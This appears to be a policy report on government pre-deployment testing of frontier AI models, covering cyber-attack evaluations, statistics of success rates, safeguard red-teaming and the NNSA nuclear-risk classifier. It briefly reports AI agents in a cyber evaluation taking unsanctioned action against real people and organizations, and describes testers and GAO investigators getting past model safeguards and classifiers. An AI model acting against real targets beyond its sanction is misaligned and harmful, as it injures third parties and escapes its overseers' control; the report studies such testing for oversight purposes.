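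Counting a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts works makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again. The rule suits biology much less, since a failed attempt may take months and the amateur may not learn what went wrong.

Automated tests can also miss what a person and a model could do together, so UK AISI had specialists step in when the model got stuck. On one challenge at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years' experience, Claude could not write a working attack even after they gave it the right strategy and part of the code. On a harder one, it kept finding two of the three weaknesses but could not use the third, even with hints. These failures are better evidence of inability than a low score, because the testers had ruled out the most obvious other explanations.

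A success generally proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the test was poor. The 2024 testers first ran each evaluation on practice tasks, checked the results for their own mistakes, and fixed those before running the full set. They still found faults afterwards. UK AISI had to repair the tool the model used to run its code, which raised the scores.

Realistic cyber tests also put people outside the test at risk. According to UK AISI, agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. An isolated network prevents this if the isolation works, but it also cuts off internet access, which a real attacker would have.

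### Comparing the model with others and with people

A model's test scores are hard to interpret without scores from other models. The 2024 testers compared their results with those of the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. If the public already has a model that is just as good at hacking, releasing another adds little to the danger.

The upgraded Claude was slightly ahead in some tests and slightly behind in others. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, it solved 36% of UK AISI's 14 apprentice-level challenges, while the best other model solved 29%, a difference of only one challenge. In AI development, it achieved on average 57% of the best improvement humans had made to a set of smaller models, compared with 48% for the next best model, but the joint report found no statistically significant advance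 on the previous Claude.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss a large overall gain in capability, because small increases add up over many releases. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level hacking challenge from UK AISI's set. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of its attempts on such challenges, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Testers therefore also need fixed points of comparison, and human performance is the obvious one.

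Human baselines are also imperfect, because a winning team's time in a hacking contest depends on the size of the team. UK AISI prefers to time experts on its own tasks, but it has done so for only a little over a third of them and estimates the times for the rest, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It uses these times to calculate the length of task, in expert hours, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

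UK AISI's test was no longer hard enough to measure how capable Mythos Preview was. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though UK AISI had deliberately limited how much text the model could process.

### What three successes in ten attempts prove

As a harder test, UK AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

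Suppose a regulator wants to know how often Mythos Preview would succeed if it tried again and again. The best single guess is 30%, but ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. A common way to express this, the Wilson interval, keeps every true success rate *p* for which three out of ten would not be surprising:

|0.3 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10)

The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Solving for *p* gives a range from about 11% to 60%. A more cautious method gives 7% to 65%. The table applies the same calculation to UK AISI's other results, which cover a newer version of Mythos Preview and a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, on industrial control systems.

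| Model and simulated attack | Attempts that finished | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Any model that never finishes | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |

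The regulator can conclude that the model can carry out the whole attack without human help, since it did so three times. Even the bottom of the range is worrying, because an attacker whose tool works 11% of the time has a 69% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

The regulator cannot conclude that the newer version is better at The Last Ones, because the ranges for three and six successes overlap widely. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which the first version never finished, makes an improvement more likely. The regulator also could not apply a rule such as "restrict any model that succeeds more than half the time", because both ranges include 50%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range would narrow to between 22% and 40%, entirely below that threshold. But UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, so 100 attempts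 could use 10 billion. A model that fails ten times out of ten might still succeed a quarter of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that a model is harmless.

The largest uncertainty is whether the simulated network resembles a real one, and more attempts would not reduce it. The Last Ones has no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The 11% to 60% range applies to one undefended network, and a bank's network could be far harder to attack.

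### Whether the safeguards hold

A capable model may be safe to release if its safeguards reliably prevent misuse. To test the safeguards, experts try to get harmful answers out of the protected model. They need a list of requests that the model should refuse and a way to judge whether an answer would really help someone misuse it, because a nonsensical answer does little harm even if the model agreed to the request.

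In 2024, US AISI used publicly known methods to attack the safeguards built into Claude 3.5 Sonnet and defeated them in most cases. UK AISI added methods of its own and routinely got past the safeguards. Both results matched earlier findings about other companies' models. They covered only the safeguards that the institutes tested, and a developer can add others, such as monitoring accounts and closing suspicious ones.

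By 2025 Anthropic had added classifiers that check conversations for harmful content. Both institutes attacked several versions of them, before and after release, on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found a number of ways to get past them. Anthropic usually fixed the specific weakness, but it redesigned the system after one attack exposed a whole class of problems. This is Anthropic's own account, and it doesn't include figures for how long the testers needed or how often they still succeed. UK AISI has confirmed the collaboration and that it is meant to strengthen the developers' defences as well as inform governments.

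Given enough time, skilled testers with inside information will probably get past most safeguards, so a report that they succeeded is not very informative. A regulator would also want to know how many days it took and whether someone without their access could do the same, but these details are missing.

In the spring of 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as ordinary customers, without telling the companies. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four products refused some requests or suspended accounts, but that the investigators still got usable information about planning an attack from each of them in less than 12 hours. Because the developers had no warning, the test covered the safeguards that the public encounters, including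 account suspensions.

GAO tested each of the four products only once, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) noted. GAO agreed with Anthropic that this was too few tests for statistical significance or for comparing the products. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. A control group with a search engine and no chatbot would have shown how much the chatbots added. GAO showed that the safeguards can fail within a day, but not how much worse off the public is as a result.

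### Reporting the results

The 2024 government testers gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them on 19 November, four weeks after it. They warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. The warning was justified, because they had measured a few abilities in a short time. A release decision, which Anthropic made itself in this case, also depends on who will use the model, what other protections exist and how much risk is acceptable.

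Sharing results privately first lets a developer fix a weakness before criminals read about it. It also lets the developer dispute a finding before the public knows about it. Publishing the results soon afterwards remedies this. Both institutes published results in 2024, though UK AISI held back its biology results.

### The voluntary review of June 2026

President Trump ordered the American government's newer procedure, a voluntary review of models' cyber abilities, in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

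Under the White House order, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get them. A developer can ask for the director's decision while a model is still under development, and the government must protect the company's secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff. The order creates no licence or permit, so the developer can release the model whatever the government finds.

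The practical delay can exceed a month because the public usually gets a model later than the trusted partners, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the month as a compromise between the 90 days in the earlier draft and the 14 that some in the industry wanted. A month is probably enough to run existing cyber tests, but finding new ways around new safeguards is harder to fit in. Anthropic found with both institutes that the more complex weaknesses came to light through sustained work with people who knew the system well.

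Outsiders still know little about how the review works. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). As of 10 September, the White House had still not released it (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA wants access to all AI models, but in August its deputy director declined to say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

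The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the evaluation standards, since they already have secure facilities and defence contracts and take no money from AI developers. These centres would improve the tests but would be less useful against political pressure, because they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The article also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. This seems easy to accept, since early access to a powerful security tool is commercially valuable and companies that don't get it will want to know why.

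In September, six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee both under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. This is useful, but a company whose controls work perfectly can still be wrong about what its model can do, and a government test is supposed to catch that mistake.

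### Testing a model and using a model to test networks

American agencies had been using Mythos to test their own classified systems when reports emerged in June 2026 that it had found security holes in them. This seemed to be the most alarming test result yet, but it came from a test of the agencies' systems rather than of the model.

A security team tests a network by attacking it with the best tool available and repairing whatever weaknesses it finds. If Mythos finds 50 weaknesses this way, the team can't tell from that exercise alone whether Mythos is very capable or the network is badly maintained. To test the model, an examiner would have to run other models against the same network from the same starting point, so that differences in the results come from the models.

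Most public knowledge of the exercise comes from an Associated Press report, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). An unnamed American official told Finley that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had worked together under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to secure critical software. The official said the model identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing on 11 June that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

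The difference between the two accounts matters because a model may notice that a server runs an outdated program with a known flaw and still be unable to use it to break in. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found weaknesses that it could not exploit. Mythos Preview is far better at exploiting them, so Warner's version is possible. The official's account is safer to rely on, because the official distinguished between finding a flaw and exploiting it, while Warner was repeating what someone else had told him and left that distinction out.

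That month, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives provided some of the missing comparison. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of them regularly used other models for the same work. They had a reason to play down the danger, because they were asking the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, but they also had daily experience with the alternatives. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government was lifting the restrictions by 1 July.

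Parts of the NSA also used Mythos 5 until June, when they lost access during a dispute between Anthropic and the government (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Such experience is valuable to an agency that has to judge models, but it cannot replace a controlled test, because people who use a tool for work rarely record how often it fails or whether another tool would have done as well.

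### The dispute over British access

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. It covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. A senior American official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company confirmed the request to Kelly. According to Kelly, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British.

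Washington has a reasonable case for seeing the models first. If a model can find weaknesses in software that the American government uses, American officials will want to know before any foreign agency does, even a friendly one. The request was also formally for a delay rather than a ban. But the companies had already launched the models when the story appeared. From then on, the British could test them as customers do, with the safeguards on. Such tests reveal much less about what a model can do than tests of the unprotected versions Anthropic supplied in 2025, and any weakness they find is in a model the public can already use.

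Mistakes are also harder to notice when only one institute tests a model. In 2024 the two institutes separately tested the same upgraded Claude model. US AISI found that it solved one challenge fewer than the best other model, and UK AISI, using different challenges, found it slightly ahead. Together these results made a strong case that the upgrade had changed little, while either one alone would have been easier to misread. Each institute also published tests that the other did not, such as US AISI's biology tests and UK AISI's attempts to help the model with hints. They have continued to work together on foreign models, and in 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

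The public would lose most if American officials tested a model first and kept the results secret while the British tested it late or not at all, because outsiders would mostly have to rely on the developer's word for what the model can do. The government test results on Mythos Preview in this report come from UK AISI, which published them with the number of attempts and a frank list of limitations. The American Center stopped publishing during the summer. If both governments received the model on the same day, as in 2024, American officials would lose only their head start.

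## Testing for nuclear-weapons risk with classified knowledge

An AI developer can see whether a model has broken into a practice network, but it can't check for itself whether a model's account of a nuclear weapon is right, because the people who know aren't allowed to tell anyone without a clearance. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) have worked around this obstacle since April 2024. Their project is the most concrete support so far for Anthropic's view that the government has to do some of the testing itself.

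To grade an answer about weapons design, an examiner needs a good question, the correct answer, and an idea of how much a nearly correct answer would help someone. All of this can be secret. Grades can also reveal secrets, so NNSA can't solve the problem by grading the answers itself and sending Anthropic only the results. If a model gives five different figures for the same part of a design, reporting that the third is right gives away a secret, and reporting that the first two are wrong narrows the search. A list of facts that the model must never mention would be worse, because it would put a summary of the country's weapons secrets on the servers of a company that foreign spies want to break into.

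Under U.S. law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article about the Atomic Energy Act and AI, describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A chatbot might also produce secret information without its developer noticing, since few people at an AI company would know which information counts as secret.

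Developers can still test for public knowledge on their own. Google tested its Gemma 3 models with an internal set of multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and concluded in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) that the models knew little about these subjects. A low score on such a test is reassuring, because a model that gets textbook facts wrong probably can't go far beyond them. A high score would be hard to interpret, because the model might be able to help build a weapon or might only be able to repeat textbook facts.

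### Claude in a Top Secret environment

From April 2024, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret computing environment, where their questions and verdicts could stay secret. They looked for ways that people could misuse the model to develop weapons. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

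The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. NNSA was testing that model after its release to customers in June 2024, whereas the Center and its British counterpart tested the upgraded version before its release. Anthropic later said that NNSA staff had red-teamed its models for a year before they began working together on protections. That was a sensible pace for a first attempt at an unfamiliar problem, but if every new model took as long, NNSA would mostly be testing models that their developer had already replaced.

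Because the findings were sensitive, Anthropic did not disclose them, but it told Axios in November 2024 that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could do their own tests. Outsiders therefore don't know whether NNSA ever got anything useful for a weapon out of Claude, and NNSA can't easily tell them. If it announced each time that a model had proved harmless, people could infer from a missing announcement that a model was dangerous. If it announced that a model had given dangerous answers, it would direct people who wanted a weapon to that model. NNSA could, however, publish how many models it had tested, from which companies, and how long after release. Those facts would help outsiders judge whether the testing keeps up with the industry, and they would be of little use to a bomb maker.

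Marina Favaro, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, said publicly that only the federal government has the expertise to judge some of the risks AI poses to national security. Wendin Smith, an associate administrator at NNSA, said her agency's expertise was uniquely suited to the task. Both organizations had an interest in saying so, since NNSA gains a new role and Anthropic gains a government check on its product. But for nuclear weapons the claim needs little outside support, because the law largely restricts knowledge of the correct answers to the government.

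President Biden had signed a national security memorandum the month before, calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI for safety in classified settings. Axios thought it unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. This partnership continued, and in August 2025, seven months into Trump's second term, Anthropic announced a tool developed through it.

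### Passing on the judgement without the secrets

NNSA learns about a model by red-teaming it, but Anthropic can't fix any problems until NNSA shares its findings in a form the company is allowed to see. NNSA did this with a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see.

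The method works because the indicators describe conversations rather than weapons physics, which an answer key would have to cover. NNSA has not published its list, but a hypothetical indicator might be a user asking how to buy specialised equipment without inspectors finding out. Anyone can see that this is suspicious without knowing how a warhead works. Experts are needed to distinguish the technical questions that someone working on a weapon would ask from those that engineering students commonly ask.

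Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. The two sides then checked it in a cycle, which Anthropic describes roughly like this:

1. NNSA gave Anthropic some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and gave each one the label that it ought to receive.
3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
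4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores agreed with the expected labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and began again.

According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 synthetic prompts. These let NNSA's experts judge the classifier even though NNSA could not hand over secret material and Anthropic did not want to show the government what its customers had written. Anthropic called these constraints the most challenging part of the work, more so than the technology.

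If recognising a warning sign would reveal something secret about how weapons work, NNSA can't put it on a list for people without the right clearance. The classifier may therefore miss conversations that only a weapons designer would find alarming. NNSA could measure this gap by running the classifier on secret prompts inside its own secure system and reporting a single percentage to Anthropic, which would reveal almost nothing about any particular prompt.

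The results would overstate the classifier's accuracy if Anthropic measured it on prompts already used to improve it, because each round of correction fits a classifier more closely to the prompts in that round. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the company used the synthetic prompts "to train and test" the classifier. In its announcement, Anthropic called the results preliminary but did not say whether it had kept a fresh batch of prompts for the final measurement.

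### What 96% accuracy means

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, labelled the other 5.2% harmless, and flagged none of the harmless prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which Anthropic rounded to 96% in its headline claim. Axios at first reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and later published a correction. The difference matters because a missed prompt could let a possible weapon maker go unnoticed, while a false alarm puts an innocent customer under suspicion.

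The three published figures can be checked against each other. If *c* is the share of concerning prompts in the test, the classifier gets 94.8% of that share right and everything else right, so

accuracy = 0.948*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 − 0.052*c*

Setting the accuracy to 0.962 gives *c* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73%. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the share lies between 71% and 75%. The figures are therefore consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. An even split would have produced an accuracy of 97.4%. For example, a test with 231 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 12, and 85 harmless ones would reproduce every published figure. Its total of 316 prompts would also agree with FedScoop's "more than 300". Anthropic has not confirmed that breakdown, and other totals would fit too.

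Including many concerning prompts was reasonable because it makes the estimate of the detection rate more precise. With 219 of 231 caught, the Wilson interval (the method applied earlier to UK AISI's attack simulations) runs from about 91% to 97%. The false-alarm rate is less certain because it rests on only about 85 prompts.

Accuracy is the least useful of the three figures outside the test. If, hypothetically, 100 conversations in a million concerned weapons development, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate but would catch none of them. A developer choosing between two classifiers should look at how many real cases each one catches and how many harmless conversations it flags.

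### False alarms in a million conversations

A classifier can raise no false alarms in a small test and still have a fairly high false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless conversations, the chance that it flags none of *n* harmless test prompts is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *f* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. A clean result on 150 harmless prompts can therefore rule out rates above about 2%, while a clean result on 85 can only rule out rates above about 3.5%.

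The table applies this to a million harmless conversations plus the assumed 100 concerning ones, of which the classifier catches 95. Only the row for 85 prompts is close to what the published results imply. The other rows show what larger tests would have established.

| Harmless prompts tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | False flags per million harmless conversations | Share of flags that are real |
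|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3.5% | 35,000 | 1 in 370 |
| 150 | 2% | 20,000 | 1 in 210 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may be far lower. The test cannot distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 3%. The million conversations should also all be about nuclear subjects, since the harmless test prompts were. A classifier is much less likely to wrongly flag an unrelated request, such as one for a recipe.

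In the 150-prompt row, a reviewer would read about 210 flagged conversations for every correct flag. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 20,095 would take about 3,350 hours, more than a year and a half of one person's work, and by the end that person would probably be dismissing flags out of habit.

Suppose a second check clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the real ones (again, assumed figures). That leaves 200 false flags and about 85 real ones, so nearly a third of the remaining cases are real, and one person can read them all in just over a week. The second check also wrongly clears about ten real cases, on top of the five that the classifier never flagged. If it clears only 90% of the false flags, 2,000 of them remain and about 1 in 24 cases is real. The workload for human reviewers therefore depends mostly on the second check, and Anthropic has published no error rates for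 it.

### Errors in live use

Anthropic uses the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It says the classifier performed well on this traffic, but that real conversations were more complex and surprising than the synthetic ones.

The clearest failure came when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons back into the news. The classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events, although Anthropic had inferred from the test that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. If false alarms become more common during a crisis, a single fixed rate can't describe them. A test written in a quiet month would miss the increase, and the extra flags would come just when reviewers most need to notice a genuine one.

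Anthropic handled these errors with what it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context was enough to identify the exchanges as discussion of current events. A message asking how quickly a country could make a bomb looks alarming by itself, but much less so beside others about that evening's headlines. This step is the second check in the worked example, and by Anthropic's account it removed false flags. It can't catch a concerning conversation that the classifier passed as harmless, because it reviews only flagged conversations.

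To show that the classifier catches real threats, Anthropic reported that it had flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of the company's own red-teamers. They didn't know the classifier was running, so they could not have adapted their prompts to it. But because red-teamers write alarming prompts as part of their job, their prompts probably resembled those in the synthetic test. Someone with a real plan to misuse Claude would have good reason to sound like a student, and Anthropic has not reported any such case, whether caught or missed.

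The classifier's reach also depends on the percentage of traffic it checks, which Anthropic has not given. If it were 10%, a single concerning conversation would have a 9.5% chance of being flagged, and someone who held 30 such conversations would have about a 95% chance of at least one flag. The second figure assumes that the classifier's successes and failures are independent, which they probably aren't, because a person who phrases things innocently once will do so again. Still, sampling is much more likely to catch a long project, such as building a weapon, than a single question.

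Accounts differ on what happens after a conversation is flagged. The trade press article *NNSA teams up with AI company* (Salem, 2025) describes a system that blocks concerning conversations so that sensitive information never reaches the user, while Anthropic's own text describes identifying and monitoring them. Monitoring leaves room for review, but the user may get an answer before anyone looks. Blocking prevents the answer but turns every false alarm into a refusal, which in the 150-prompt case would mean up to 20,000 per million harmless conversations. Because the evidence on false alarms is thin, monitoring was the better way to start.

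### Whether the model has any secrets to give

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the project is largely for show. A notice from the institute summarises her view that Anthropic's promise is both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier has nothing to protect.

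If she is right, the year of red-teaming also proves less than it seems to. NNSA's experts might have failed to get weapons secrets out of Claude because its safeguards were good, because their questions were poor, or because Claude did not contain them, and only the first would be evidence that Anthropic's protections work. The announcement can also make Claude seem more capable, because it leaves the impression that Claude could have helped with nuclear weapons if Anthropic had not stopped it. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published evidence that it could.

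Anthropic defended the project as a way to monitor models as they become more capable. Its announcement did not claim that Claude could already supply a working weapon design. The company also cited the classifier's record in live use, though the only people the classifier was confirmed to have caught there were Anthropic employees.

Phillips's student project answers Khlaaf better than anything in Anthropic's announcement. Phillips worked only from public sources, and the government still classified the result, so a model trained without secrets might still produce them. His case has limits, since nobody built his design, and a determined student thinking for months is different from a 2024 chatbot predicting text. But Khlaaf's objection depends on models mostly repeating what they have read, and it gets weaker as they become better at working things out.

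A second reply doesn't depend on what Claude knows, because the classifier responds to what the user is trying to do. Someone who sincerely tries to get a bomb design from a chatbot is worth knowing about even if every answer is wrong, just as police would want to know about someone who tried to hire a hitman, even if the hitman was really an actor. The classifier is therefore useful today for identifying such people, if Anthropic does something sensible with the flags. But Khlaaf's scepticism about current models is reasonable when applied to the promise that Claude won't help build a weapon.

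Specialists in nuclear security partly support her, for a different reason. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, held workshops with such experts together with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) concludes that a malicious group's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that hazardous knowledge matters less. It suggests that stress-testing nuclear facilities' defences may be more appropriate than focusing on what AI models can do.

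The workshop participants worried most about the theft of material and the sabotage of facilities. Both depend on information about particular places, such as layouts, transport schedules and the configuration of security systems. Much of this information is public but scattered, and in the past people often had to request it and piece it together by hand. A model that collects and combines it could save an attacker much of that work without using classified information. It could also help to plan an attack or write convincing messages to deceive staff. Anthropic describes its indicators as signs of weapons development, so a classifier built on them might well miss someone who asks only about fences, shift changes and lorry routes.

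The classifier is likely to catch only groups that have obtained nuclear material but lack expertise, and foreign specialists who use Claude for convenience. A state with a weapons programme has its own physicists and can run an open model on its own computers, where no American company can watch. A terrorist group without material can't build a nuclear weapon however good its instructions are. Groups with material but no expertise are rare, but the classifier is still worth running because one such group could cause a catastrophe and the classifier costs little to run. Because they are rare, though, Anthropic should say more precisely whom it wants the classifier to catch.

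### Testing without the secrets

Some researchers have tried to avoid the need for classified information. The workshop experts told the Frontier Model Forum that progress on weapons questions was difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The Forum therefore worked on protecting nuclear material and facilities, a step that comes before any weapon exists. It hopes to develop tests of dangerous capabilities that use no sensitive information. Secrecy was still a problem there, though a smaller one, because the weaknesses of real plants are often secret too.

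*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. It describes how to run uplift studies for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons with participants who have some technical education but no expertise. For each kind of weapon, the researchers set a minimum and maximum level of knowledge for recruits and ask them to plan an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties.

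In the nuclear case, the plan starts with choosing a type of weapon, a material and a target, then covers acquiring resources, transporting them across an international border and protecting oneself. Real cases inspired the parts about transport and borders. No step involves designing a device, so a company could run the study and grade the plans without secret knowledge of warheads.

This approach and NNSA's complement each other. An uplift study can test whether a chatbot makes amateurs better planners, which is the part of the danger that the workshop experts took most seriously. But a developer still needs someone with a clearance to check whether the chatbot's physics is right, though that check is less urgent if the experts are right about material.

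### Who else uses the classifier

Anthropic said in August 2025 that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, as a blueprint that any developer could use in partnership with NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. Widespread use would matter more than any improvement to Claude's version, because a person refused by one chatbot can try another.

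More than a year later, there is little public sign that other members of the Frontier Model Forum have adopted the classifier. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page lists shared threat models, evaluations and protective measures among the group's aims. The Forum's January 2026 update links to Anthropic's work and mentions classifiers as one of several possible safeguards, alongside removing certain information from models. The Forum doesn't report in either place that another member has adopted the classifier. Companies could have done so quietly, since the Forum publishes on this subject only after careful review, for fear of helping attackers or giving them ideas. But a developer has little to lose by announcing that it screens for nuclear misuse, and Anthropic announced its classifier at once.

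Copying the tool may also be harder than the spokesperson suggested. Companies can easily share code and methods through an industry body, but the indicators belong to NNSA, which would have to agree to give them to each company. NNSA's few qualified experts would also have to spend time checking each company's results, as they did Anthropic's. The maker of an openly released model could not use the classifier in the same way, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

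Anthropic thinks the same kind of partnership could work in other areas of national security. It is most likely to work where officials can describe suspicious behaviour without revealing the secret that makes it suspicious. Chemical weapons may be one such area.

### The Energy Department as tester, partner and customer

Anthropic says it was the first frontier lab to work with NNSA, which is part of the Energy Department, and the national laboratories on testing models for danger. Its work with the department soon extended beyond this testing. It later joined the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam", where scientists from several laboratories tried Claude on problems from their own fields, including searching the literature, planning experiments and writing code. The scientists were testing how useful the model was, and Anthropic could use a good result to help sell it.

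A multi-year partnership followed as part of the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to use AI in science. Anthropic says the partnership could affect work at all 17 national laboratories, and offers Claude and a team of engineers to build tools for the researchers. Among its past projects with the department, it lists the nuclear classifier and the introduction of Claude at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design the country's nuclear weapons. Much of the announcement describes what Anthropic "seeks" or "aspires" to do, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's aims than of work under way.

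The department thus both tests and uses Anthropic's models. NNSA has strong reasons to take nuclear secrets seriously, so it is unlikely to overlook a dangerous answer for the sake of a software contract. But the more the laboratories rely on Claude, the more awkward it becomes for one part of the department to report that Claude is dangerous. Because the findings are secret, nobody outside could notice if the reports became milder.

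NNSA has since authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, also with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Anthropic's request for classified computing power left open which agency should own it. A facility like this could meet that request, although NNSA announced it as support for the Genesis Mission and did not mention testing models. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said at the time that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI because industry invests so much more.

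The department has also built a testbed called Mjölnir with Lawrence Livermore. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, utilities, grid operators and laboratories can upload a model and attack it to see how easily it leaks information or can be manipulated. They can compare models under the same attacks, which outsiders cannot do through NNSA's secret work. But Mjölnir deals with the reliability of AI in the energy industry and does not cover weapons knowledge.

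### The order to stop working with Anthropic

At the end of February 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted that only American law should limit its use of the model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could bar tens of thousands of contractors from using the company's AI in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon and other agencies had six months to phase out the products they used, according to the Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic's AI*.

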